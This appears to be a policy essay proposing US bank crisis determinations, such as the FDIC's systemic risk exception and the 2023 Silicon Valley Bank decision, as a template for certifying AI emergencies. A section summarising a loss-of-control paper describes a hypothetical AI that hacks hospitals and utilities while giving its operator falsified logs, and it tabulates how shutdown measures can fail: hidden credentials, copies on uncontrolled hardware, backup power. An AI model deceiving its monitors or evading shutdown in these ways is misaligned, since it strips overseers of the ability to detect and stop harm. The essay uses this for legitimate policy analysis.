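# Financial Crisis Determinations as a Model for Declaring AI Emergencies

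## What a crisis determination is, and how an AI emergency would be declared today

In United States law, a crisis determination is a formal finding by named officials that events meet a legal standard, which gives those officials a power they otherwise lack. The best-known examples are in finance. When a large bank fails or credit markets freeze, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, which insures bank deposits), the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and the Treasury can find over a weekend that the legal conditions are met, then spend or lend money in ways the law otherwise forbids. Congress has not enacted an equivalent for artificial intelligence. An AI emergency certification would be a determination that a danger from an AI system meets a legal standard for emergency action, such as an order to suspend a model or shut it down. Several 2026 bills would create emergency powers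 over AI, including a "kill switch" measure under which, DW reported, a company would disable or throttle technical processes to stop a rogue program.

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, noted that the speech changed no law, since only the president can formally declare a national emergency. No vote followed. Sanders was addressing Congress. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, reported from his prepared remarks that he would cite warnings of human extinction from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and that he plans to reintroduce a bill in 2027. The bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set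 safety rules.

While Sanders had made a declaration but had no power to act on it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, was getting results without one. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters dispatch based on two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had held off since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request from the administration but found it unclear whether every company had complied. The companies had told the government that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly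 could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The companies have said less. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two firms had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. The statement does not mention a pause or a legal order. Neither Geo News nor VandeHei describes a signed finding behind the request, or a statute that such a finding would have to satisfy. The NSA is now considering wider rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not determine whether the agency intends these as formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

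People disagree about whether the pause was a good decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to take charge of code-breaking research, and VandeHei called the cooperation smart and proactive. But the security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to do the research that American ones cannot. One of the anonymous sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months of work, when Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

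A decision of this kind, whether it concerns a bank or a model, can be judged by whether it was fast enough, whether it was right given what officials knew at the time, and whether anyone could hold them to account for it. The NSA's request does well on speed. VandeHei dates the private talks to the summer, and the first pause began in October, weeks before the agency's public warning of December 2. Outsiders cannot tell whether the request was right, because the companies are withholding their methods and exact discovery timelines. It does worst on accountability, because without a written finding, a court or a congressional committee has very little to examine. The public also had no single authoritative account to go by. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

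### Bank runs and the powers that answer them

Financial law has long had to deal with fast decisions on poor information because of how banks work. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and puts most of the money into loans and bonds that pay back over years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $95 million and holds $10 million in cash and $90 million in sound long-term loans. If it waits, it can pay everyone. If it has to sell the loans today, it may get only 80 cents on the dollar, or $72 million, leaving $82 million to cover $95 million of claims. The first depositors in the queue get all their money, and the last $13 million of claims goes unpaid.

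A depositor who merely suspects that others are about to withdraw does best to withdraw first. When many depositors do this, the result is a bank run, which can destroy a bank even if its loans were good. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalised this logic in 1983. They showed that calm and panic are both self-fulfilling, and that a rumour can move a bank from calm to panic.

Deposit insurance from the FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category, so customers below the limit have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Customers can still rush to withdraw deposits above the limit, known as uninsured deposits. These made up most of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. When a bank fails, the FDIC takes it into receivership, a legal process in which the agency takes over the bank and settles its debts.

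Trouble at one bank can also spread to others, which economists call contagion. The failed bank may owe them money. Its hurried sales push down the price of bonds they also hold. And their depositors start to wonder whether their bank made the same mistakes. Systemic risk is the danger that contagion spreads far enough to damage the whole financial system, and with it the supply of credit to households and businesses.

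A central bank can interrupt the process by acting as lender of last resort. In the example above, it would lend cash against the $90 million of loans, the bank would pay whoever wanted to withdraw, and the loans would stay on the books until they were repaid. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of *The Economist*, gave the classic rule in *Lombard Street* (1873): lend freely, at a high rate, against good collateral. Judging whether the collateral is good is the hard part, because officials may have only hours to decide whether a bank is short of cash or insolvent. If they guess wrong, the central bank may not get its money back.

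American law has three main determinations for such situations, and they do quite different things.

- **The systemic risk exception** waives a cost rule. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. If officials find that this least-cost resolution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, the FDIC may spend more, for instance to protect every depositor.
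- **Section 13(3)** of the Federal Reserve Act opens a lending programme. The Federal Reserve ordinarily lends to banks. On a finding of "unusual and exigent circumstances" it may lend well beyond them.
- **FSOC designation** puts a firm under supervision. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators under the chairmanship of the Treasury secretary, votes that a nonbank firm such as an insurer could threaten financial stability, and the Federal Reserve then supervises that firm.

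The exception and the emergency loans are used once a crisis is under way, and they mostly provide money to people who want it. Designation comes before any crisis and imposes new obligations on the firm, so the firm has a reason to fight it. An emergency order against an AI developer would be rushed, like a bank rescue, and unwelcome to the developer, like a designation.

### Frontier models and loss of control

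A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bills usually define frontier models by how much computing power or money went into training them. A model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware.

Lawmakers most often think of an AI emergency as a loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from the research organisation RAND, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The paper separates this from misuse by a person and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases the government can order an owner to act.

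The main scenario is deliberately modest. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased space in a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. Throughout, it gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring does not reveal the attacks.

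Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs, and each can fail:

| Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection from networks, cancelling credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials nobody knows about |
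| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Compelled disconnection from networks | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal authority is untested or ill-suited |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

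They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway system quickly. Even a lawful order might achieve little, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Officials turn to the last option only when the others fail. Colgan and colleagues say one reason the others might fail is that people cannot agree fast enough that the system is out of control. A determination procedure is meant to settle that disagreement, but it must rely on evidence the system may have falsified and on people the system may be trying to deceive. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism seems right, and it limits what any legal model can offer, because officials with the authority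 to stop a system would still have to locate the machines.

### The National Emergencies Act

The obvious way for the president to declare an AI emergency today is through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president declares an emergency and specifies the statutory powers he intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency or require him to get anyone's agreement. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein counts 137 provisions of federal law that a declaration makes available, on subjects including military deployment, communications and agriculture. Healy of the libertarian Cato Institute told a Senate committee that most of them require little more than the president's signature on the declaration.

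Ending an emergency is much harder than declaring one. A declaration lapses after a year, but the president can renew it. Under the original Act, Congress could end an emergency by a majority vote in each house, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn executive action that way, and in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to continue.

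It is doubtful that much of this would help with a dangerous model. The two closest powers long predate frontier models. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to seize or shut down facilities for wire communication, but only after he proclaims a state or threat of war, and it is unclear whether a data centre running a model counts as such a facility. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) allows him to block transactions and freeze assets, but only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. IEEPA would easily cover a foreign group that stole an American model, but government lawyers would have to stretch the facts to apply it to a model that escaped its Californian developer's control on servers in Virginia.

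Presidents have shown some willingness to stretch their emergency powers. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to fund a border wall after Congress had refused the money, and said he "didn't need to do this". In 2022 Joe Biden tried to use an emergency law to cancel student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Goitein counts nine new national emergencies in the first eight months of Trump's second term, and believes almost all were meant to get around Congress on policy.

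Mistakes about individuals can also take months to correct. After the attacks of September 2001, the government used IEEPA to freeze the accounts of Garad Jama, an American citizen who ran a money-transfer business in Minneapolis. According to Healy, Jama could not pay rent or buy groceries, and the government removed him from its list for lack of evidence only after nine months and a lawsuit. The National Emergencies Act lets a president act very quickly, but it does almost nothing to make him show that he is right, and it gives Congress a remedy it can rarely use.

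### What officials have used instead

No president has had to test those powers on a frontier model, because the government has found other tools. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's response that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

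VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He says the agency has this role because no other federal body has the staff and skill to test the top models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) examined the administration's framework for AI models in October, when the government had not published it and it was unclear even which models it covered. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) had objected in June that Trump's executive order on AI relied on broad discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

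*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make emergency powers routine before any actual emergency occurs, which might be a reason not to give the government another one. The history of the National Emergencies Act supports that worry. In 1976, a Senate committee was alarmed by four simultaneous emergencies, and by the time Healy testified there were 43.

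But the June order and the autumn pause happened without any new power. Refusing to write a procedure for AI emergencies would leave officials free to go on acting through export rules and private requests. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, a later article on kill switches, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that it remains unclear who would activate one, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. The financial statutes settle the equivalent questions before a crisis, with named officials, a defined power and a written standard.

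## The FDIC's systemic risk exception

Congress wrote the systemic risk exception in 1991 to make bailouts harder, although it has a reputation as a bailout power. Before then, the FDIC's own board could decide to rescue a large bank, whatever the cost. The exception still allowed rescues but required the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to agree to them.

### Rescues before 1991

When Congress set up the FDIC in 1933, the agency could deal with a failed bank only by selling its assets and paying depositors up to the insurance limit. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress (2026), in *"Least-Cost" Resolution*, traces how Congress added to its options. From 1935 the FDIC could help a healthy bank take over a failed one. From 1950 it could also put money into a troubled bank to keep it open, if it found the bank "essential to provide adequate banking service in the community". The FDIC seldom made that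 finding, partly because many communities had plenty of other banks. In 1982 Congress stopped requiring this finding for any rescue that would cost less than liquidating the bank. The FDIC used this kind of help, known as open-bank assistance, eight times between 1950 and 1981 and 24 times between 1982 and 1986.

The FDIC still had to find that a bank was essential before rescuing it at a higher cost than liquidation. After that, it could ignore cost, and the standard was worded loosely enough to cover harm far beyond the bank's own community.

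The FDIC relied on that clause in 1984 to save Continental Illinois of Chicago, the country's seventh-largest bank. The bank had nearly tripled its domestic business lending in five years, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the period. It had also bought $1 billion of loans, many of them for speculative oil and gas exploration, from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. Continental had few retail customers and depended on short-term money, much of it from abroad. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* reports that insurance covered only 15 percent of its deposits.

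In May 1984, rumours that Continental was close to bankruptcy started a run. Within days the bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve to replace lost deposits, and a $4.5 billion loan package from 16 other banks failed to stop the run. Regulators then arranged $2 billion of new capital, $1.5 billion of it from the FDIC. The FDIC also promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although deposit insurance was then capped at $100,000. After two months without finding a buyer, the FDIC took over $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in another $1 billion, removed the top managers and took 80 percent ownership of the bank. It later put its loss at about $1.1 billion.

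The FDIC defended the rescue by counting the smaller banks that kept money at Continental. There were almost 2,300, of which 66 had more than their entire capital there and another 113 had at least half. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that the count overstated the danger because it ignored deposit insurance and the money a liquidation would have recovered. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, replied that the small banks would still probably have lost more than $1 billion and that a number of them would have failed. Both points seem fair. But the argument took place after the rescue, and the law had not required anyone outside the FDIC to accept the count beforehand.

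The rescue also looked unfair to smaller banks. In 1983 and 1984 the FDIC had experimented with giving uninsured depositors at 13 failed banks only part of their money, so that large depositors would have a reason to watch where they banked. The Continental rescue ended the experiment. C. T. Conover, the official who supervised national banks, then told Congress that regulators could not simply pay off insured depositors and liquidate any of the 11 largest banks.

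### What Congress changed in 1991

By the end of the 1980s, the cost of bank failures had become a political scandal. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) partly blames forbearance, the practice of letting troubled banks stay open, which in many cases increased their eventual losses. According to Kress, failures of banks and savings institutions cost close to $200 billion, including more than $130 billion of taxpayers' money. The FDIC's fund for banks fell from $18 billion in 1987 to $9 billion in 1990. Between 1985 and 1990, the FDIC fully protected more than 99 percent of uninsured deposits, so large depositors had little reason to care whether their bank was sound.

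Some members of Congress wanted to bar the government from ever protecting uninsured depositors. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that officials would sometimes have to cover every depositor at a large bank to protect the wider economy, but that other large banks could fail without much disruption. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) mostly followed his view. It made least-cost resolution the rule and allowed one exception, for systemic risk.

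FDICIA narrowed the FDIC's discretion. Under the 1982 test, a rescue only had to be cheaper than liquidation. Now it has to be the cheapest of all possible methods, and the FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors if doing so would add to the fund's losses. The FDIC also can no longer set cost aside by finding that a bank is essential to its community. An exception now requires the Treasury secretary to find serious harm to the economy or the financial system.

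The rule had a large effect on ordinary failures. Uninsured depositors went without full protection in 19 percent of the cases the FDIC handled from 1986 through 1991, and in 62 percent from 1992 through 1994. Officials did not use the exception until September 2008.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank fails with $6 billion of insured deposits, $4 billion of uninsured deposits, and no other creditors. Its assets will sell for $8 billion. The FDIC is considering two ways to resolve it.

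The FDIC could pay the insured depositors their $6 billion and liquidate the bank. It would then take over their claims and share the proceeds with the uninsured depositors. Since the $8 billion in proceeds has to cover $10 billion of claims, the FDIC and the uninsured depositors would each get 80 cents on the dollar. The FDIC would recover $4.8 billion.

Or the FDIC could sell the whole bank. A buyer offers to take on all $10 billion of deposits but values the assets and customers at only $8.3 billion, so it asks the FDIC for the other $1.7 billion.

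| | Pay insured depositors and liquidate | Sell the whole bank |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC pays | $6.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| FDIC recovers | $4.8 billion | Nothing |
| **Cost to the fund** | **$1.2 billion** | **$1.7 billion** |
| Uninsured depositors lose | $0.8 billion | Nothing |

Liquidation would cost the deposit insurance fund $500 million less than the sale, so the least-cost rule requires it. The exception permits the sale if officials find that uninsured depositors' losses in a liquidation would set off runs at other banks.

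A better offer would make the exception unnecessary. If the buyer asked for only $1.1 billion, the sale would be cheaper than liquidation and the FDIC would have to accept it, even though uninsured depositors would lose nothing. This is roughly what happened when First Republic Bank failed in 2023. JPMorgan, the country's largest bank, made the best of four bids and took all the deposits, and no one had to invoke the exception.

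Now suppose a second bidder wants only the insured deposits and will pay $200 million for them, bringing the cost of that option down to $1 billion. Before 1991, the FDIC could still have chosen the $1.1 billion sale and protected everyone, because the sale was cheaper than liquidation. Under FDICIA, it must take the $1 billion option and let the uninsured depositors bear their losses.

The FDIC has to compare the options in present-value terms and document its assumptions, but the comparison is only as accurate as its prediction of what a failed bank's loans will sell for. Kress points out that the FDIC's estimate for Silicon Valley Bank changed by almost $6 billion during 2023. He would repeal the least-cost rule, partly for this reason and partly because it counts only the cost to the fund. The rule required the FDIC to sell First Republic to JPMorgan, regardless of how much the sale increased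 concentration in banking. In December 2025 a House member introduced the *Least Cost Exception Act* (2025), which would create a second exception to keep the very largest banks from growing through such sales.

### The steps in the statute

The exception is in section 1823(c)(4)(G) of title 12 of the U.S. Code. It works as follows.

1. **Two boards recommend it.** The FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve Board each vote on whether to recommend the exception. At least two-thirds of the members of each must be in favour, and the recommendations must be in writing. With every seat filled, that means four of the FDIC's five directors and five of the Federal Reserve's seven governors.
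2. **The Treasury secretary consults the president.** The president does not have to sign anything. The secretary makes the determination.
3. **The secretary decides whether the legal standard is met.** The secretary must find that keeping to the cheapest method would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability". The secretary must also find that action under the exception would prevent or reduce the harm.
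4. **The FDIC may act.** It can then do what is necessary to avoid or reduce the harm, such as guaranteeing uninsured deposits or selling the bank on terms that cost the fund more.

The secretary must also document the finding and notify Congress, and the FDIC must recover any loss through a special assessment.

The Treasury secretary, the FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve's board must all agree before a rescue can begin, so any of them can block it. Even after a determination, the statute permits the FDIC to act but does not require it to.

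The secretary must find both that a bank's failure would cause serious harm and that the FDIC's action would help. An AI emergency certification could use the same two-part test. Officials would then have to consider, before ordering a shutdown, whether the order could reach every copy of the model. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals neglect practical questions of this kind.

The procedure can be quick even though many people are involved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) that in 2008 and 2009 senior officials generally decided whether to use the exception over a few days, through emails, memos, calls and emergency meetings. In 2023 the whole process took roughly two days, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025).

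### The six uses

The Congressional Research Service counts six uses of the exception, five of them in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. None of those five involved a bank in receivership. The count includes two plans for which the Treasury secretary never signed a determination.

| Case | What the FDIC offered | Determination signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | A share of losses on $312 billion of loans | September 29, 2008 | Never took effect |
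| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | Guarantees of new bank debt and of certain accounts above the insurance limit | October 14, 2008 | Gain on the debt, loss on the accounts |
| Citigroup | A share of losses on about $300 billion of assets | January 15, 2009 | No payout |
| Bank of America | A share of losses on $118 billion of assets | None | Never finalised |
| Legacy loan programme | Guarantees for investors buying banks' bad loans | None | Never went beyond a pilot |
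| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | Protection of all uninsured deposits, about $231 billion at the end of 2022 | March 12, 2023, one for each bank | Estimated cost of $16.7 billion |

**Wachovia**, the country's fourth-largest bank, had lost more than $9 billion in the first half of 2008, partly on mortgages, and was about to run out of cash. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve projected that a least-cost resolution would cost the insurance fund nothing, because Wachovia's bondholders and foreign depositors would absorb the losses. But creditors of Washington Mutual, a large savings institution, had just suffered heavy losses, and officials feared that more creditor losses might make lenders abandon other banks. The FDIC therefore agreed to help Citigroup buy Wachovia's banking business. Citigroup would bear the first $42 billion of losses on a pool of loans, and the FDIC would bear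 the rest in return for $12 billion of preferred stock and warrants. A few days later Wells Fargo offered to buy all of Wachovia without help from the FDIC, and Wachovia accepted.

Treasury and FDIC officials told GAO that one sign of success was that Wachovia opened as usual on the Monday of the announcement. This is reasonable evidence that the announcement gained time, but it cannot show how much damage a failure would have done, because Wachovia did not fail.

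**The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program** went much further because it covered the whole industry. Banks had become reluctant to lend to one another, and other rich countries were already guaranteeing their own banks' debt. The FDIC guaranteed new debt issued by banks and their parent companies. It also gave unlimited coverage to accounts that pay no interest, which businesses often use for payroll. It enrolled every eligible institution automatically and charged fees to those that did not opt out. The evidence for the account guarantee was thin in one respect, because FDIC officials were not tracking withdrawals of uninsured deposits and relied on anecdotal reports from banks and their regulators.

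Institutions raised more than $600 billion of guaranteed debt. By the end of 2009, the FDIC had collected $11.0 billion in fees and surcharges and faced $6.6 billion in claims. Nearly all the claims came from the account guarantee, which had brought in only $639 million in fees. The FDIC counted the debt and account guarantees together and so did not levy a special assessment. Whether the exception could lawfully support a programme for healthy banks was disputed, because the statute refers to "an insured depository institution".

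Citigroup, the third-largest bank, needed help that November after its share price fell from over $14 to under $4 within the month. On November 23 the government announced that it would share losses on a pool of the bank's assets. Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion and a tenth of any further losses. The Treasury would pay up to $5 billion of the rest and the FDIC up to $10 billion, with a possible Federal Reserve loan beyond that. The shares rose 58 percent the next day, although the secretary did not sign the determination until January. Citigroup had recorded only $5.3 billion of losses on the pool by September 2009, and the parties ended the agreement that December. Because Citigroup also received $20 billion of new government capital in the same package, nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the FDIC.

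**Bank of America** received a similar offer in January 2009, when it was not yet under the same market pressure. The two boards sent their recommendations, but the secretary did not sign a determination because the terms were not final. In May the bank asked to withdraw. Although the agreement had never taken effect, the bank agreed to pay the government $425 million to end it, since the announcement alone had raised confidence in the bank.

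**The legacy loan programme**, announced in March 2009, was meant to get bad loans off banks' books. The FDIC would have guaranteed part of the financing for private investors who bought them alongside the government. As before, both boards recommended the exception and the secretary made no determination.

In 2023, state regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and the FDIC protected all their depositors but not their shareholders.

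GAO was concerned that the announcements made without a determination could calm markets and encourage risk-taking much as a formal determination would. The duties to document the reasons, notify Congress and submit to review apply only once the secretary makes a determination. GAO suggested that Congress require the Treasury to explain in writing why it had delayed or declined to make one. The NSA's informal request for a pause in cryptography research raises the same problem. An AI law that attached its reporting duties only to a signed certification would let officials avoid those duties by making informal requests.

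### How Dodd-Frank narrowed the exception

Congress had written the exception to deal with failing banks, but in 2008 officials used it to support banks that were open and in many cases healthy. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the FDIC can use the exception only to wind up a bank for which it is the receiver. It could no longer use it for a loss-sharing deal to keep a bank like Citigroup open, or for a guarantee programme covering the whole industry.

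Dodd-Frank created a separate procedure for guaranteeing bank debt across the industry. The Treasury secretary asks the FDIC and the Federal Reserve to determine whether there is a "liquidity event", which roughly means an exceptional and widespread loss of the ability to sell assets or borrow on normal terms. Two-thirds of each board must find that one exists and that failing to act would do serious harm. The FDIC may then design a programme for solvent banks and their parent companies, with fees to cover the expected cost. The secretary, in consultation with the president, limits the total that can be guaranteed, and the president asks Congress to approve that limit. The FDIC cannot issue guarantees until Congress passes a joint resolution of approval.

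Congress therefore requires more agreement for a programme that covers a whole industry than for action on a single failed bank. A similar division might suit AI, where officials could suspend one model on their own determination but would need a vote in Congress to halt a whole class of models. However, a vote may come too late to stop a panic. Congress dealt with this problem in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, by approving bank guarantees in advance, on condition that they ended by December 31 of that year.

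In March 2023, Dodd-Frank allowed the FDIC to use the exception to protect depositors at the two banks that had closed, but not to guarantee deposits at banks that were still open. Those banks had to turn to the Federal Reserve for emergency loans.

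## How the March 2023 bank determination was made and reviewed

On Sunday, March 12, 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen made the determinations for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. These determinations are the only ones made since Dodd-Frank narrowed the exception, and they have the best public record because GAO published a timeline of the weekend less than seven weeks later.

### From the run to the announcement

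Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday, March 8, it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise about $2.25 billion of new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday and did not have enough collateral to borrow what it needed from the Federal Reserve. Thursday's requests and those expected on Friday came to about four-fifths of the deposits it had held at the end of 2022.

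On Thursday evening the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC that the bank might fail. The heads of both agencies and the Treasury began discussing informally whether its failure would have systemic consequences. California's bank regulator closed the bank at 11:15 on Friday morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

At first the FDIC followed the least-cost rule. It moved the insured deposits into a new bank, listed 24 possible bidders, and said it would pay uninsured depositors part of their money in advance, perhaps as early as Monday. Yellen met that day with the leaders of the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Late that afternoon the FDIC learned from the Federal Reserve that Signature, a New York bank with many real estate and cryptocurrency customers, was overdrawn.

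Staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve started work on a recommendation on Saturday. The remaining steps all took place on Sunday, here in Washington time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | Yellen tells CBS News that she is working on depositors' concerns and is not considering a bailout of the banks' investors and owners |
| 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board meets and approves its recommendation |
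| 3:30 p.m. | Bids for Silicon Valley Bank are due |
| 5:00–5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves its recommendation |
| 5:45 p.m. | The Treasury has both recommendations in writing |
| 5:56 p.m. | Yellen approves both determinations |
| 6:15 p.m. | The three agencies announce the decision |
| 7:30 p.m. | The Financial Stability Oversight Council meets to hear what they have done |

The FDIC and Federal Reserve boards voted unanimously to recommend the determination, and Yellen consulted the president that Sunday. New York's regulator closed Signature the same day. On Monday both banks opened under FDIC control. The FDIC had taken over an estimated $119 billion of deposits from Silicon Valley Bank and $88.6 billion from Signature. When the banks failed, about 88 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and 67 percent of Signature's were uninsured.

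Yellen was able to give her approval 11 minutes after the Treasury received the last of the paperwork because the agencies had been working together all weekend. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve exchanged drafts, and GAO found that FDIC lawyers had shown their material to Treasury staff and revised it before the FDIC's board met. This saved time but also made the three approvals less independent than they look in the statute.

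### The evidence of contagion

The two regulators gave six reasons for the exception. They expected a least-cost resolution to cause withdrawals at other banks, drain those banks' cash, reduce lending, disrupt companies, weaken market confidence and damage the wider economy. The evidence for the withdrawals was much stronger than the evidence for the economic damage.

Over the weekend, staff at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC collected real-time figures on withdrawals and cash from the banks they supervised. Several banks with large uninsured deposits had struggled to pay customers on Friday, and Treasury staff learned of runs at more banks during the weekend. Contagion had already reached Signature, whose customers began withdrawing on Friday after hearing of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. This evidence was clearly better than the anecdotal reports of 2008.

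Officials also had direct evidence of harm to companies. Several of Silicon Valley Bank's customers could not pay their staff at the end of the week. Some payroll companies also used the bank, so employees of firms that banked elsewhere were paid late. On Friday some customers raised cash by selling their claims to uninsured deposits at 90 cents on the dollar. At that price, a company with $5 million in the bank, of which $4.75 million was uninsured, would have lost $475,000 by selling.

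An index of regional bank shares had just had its worst week since 2009, and investors were demanding higher interest rates to lend to regional banks. The forecasts of reduced lending and higher unemployment were less certain. Staff reasonably based them partly on earlier crises and economic theory, but nobody could have checked the forecasts in two days.

The Treasury's sources had weaknesses. Its staff consulted asset managers, venture capital representatives and a venture capital trade association, and some of these people had an obvious interest in a rescue. The staff also used balance sheets from December 31, before the run.

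The statute also required a finding that the FDIC's action would help. Federal Reserve staff considered protecting only part of the uninsured deposits. They thought this would do some good, but any material loss to depositors would still significantly harm the markets. They also told the Board that the cost to the insurance fund was unknown and that a full guarantee might encourage banks to take more risk. An AI emergency certification could require a similar memo that presents the case for acting, the drawbacks, and a milder option.

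### What GAO found about the effects

GAO published its full review in January 2025. To assess the guarantee's effect, it tracked daily or weekly measures of financial stress from January 2022 to December 2023 to see how each one moved after the announcement and whether March 2023 stood out from the year before.

| Measure | March 2023 | Longer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits at banks outside the largest 25 | Fell for two weeks after March 8, then began to recover | Just below the earlier level by December |
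| Cost of insuring regional banks' debt against default | Rose until the end of the month | Mostly above 2022 levels for the rest of 2023 |
| Regional bank shares | Steadied after March 13 | Approaching 2022 levels by the end of 2023 |
| Expected stock market volatility | Peaked on March 13 | Rose less than in several episodes in 2022 |
| Extra interest on large financial firms' short-term debt | Rose for about two weeks, then steadied | Peak similar to several in 2022 |
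| Chicago Federal Reserve index of 105 financial measures | Tightened for two weeks after the failures, then eased | Looser throughout than the average since 1971 |

GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions "likely helped prevent further financial instability", and the evidence would not support a much stronger claim. Stress rose and then faded within about three weeks, which one would expect whether the guarantee worked or the panic was ending anyway. Distinguishing these explanations would require observing the same banks in the same month without the guarantee, which is impossible.

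Comparing banks would not solve the problem, because no group of banks was unaffected by the guarantee. It covered deposits at only two banks but was meant to reassure depositors everywhere. A comparison could show that banks with more uninsured deposits suffered more, but not how much they would have suffered if Yellen had said no.

The Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme for open banks on the same evening, which made the guarantee's effects harder to isolate. GAO could not separate the effects of the two measures, and FDIC and Federal Reserve staff also acknowledged that it was difficult to attribute any particular change to the guarantee.

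Some of the movements were small, which could mean either that the failures were a modest shock or that the guarantee limited the shock. The guarantee did not restore confidence at once. The cost of insuring regional banks' debt kept rising for more than two weeks, and First Republic failed on May 1.

An AI emergency order would leave the same doubt. If officials suspended a model and no disaster followed, they could say they had prevented one, and the developer could say there had never been any danger. Reviewers would do better to ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, which they can do only if someone recorded that evidence.

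### Whether officials should have waited

The officials arguably moved before they had shown a need. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were only the 16th and 29th largest banks in the country, and they were unusual. At the end of 2021, uninsured deposits equalled about 80 percent of total assets at each, roughly twice the median for 19 banks of similar size. Many of their customers came from technology, venture capital or cryptocurrency. So a depositor at an ordinary regional bank had little reason to think the same thing would happen there.

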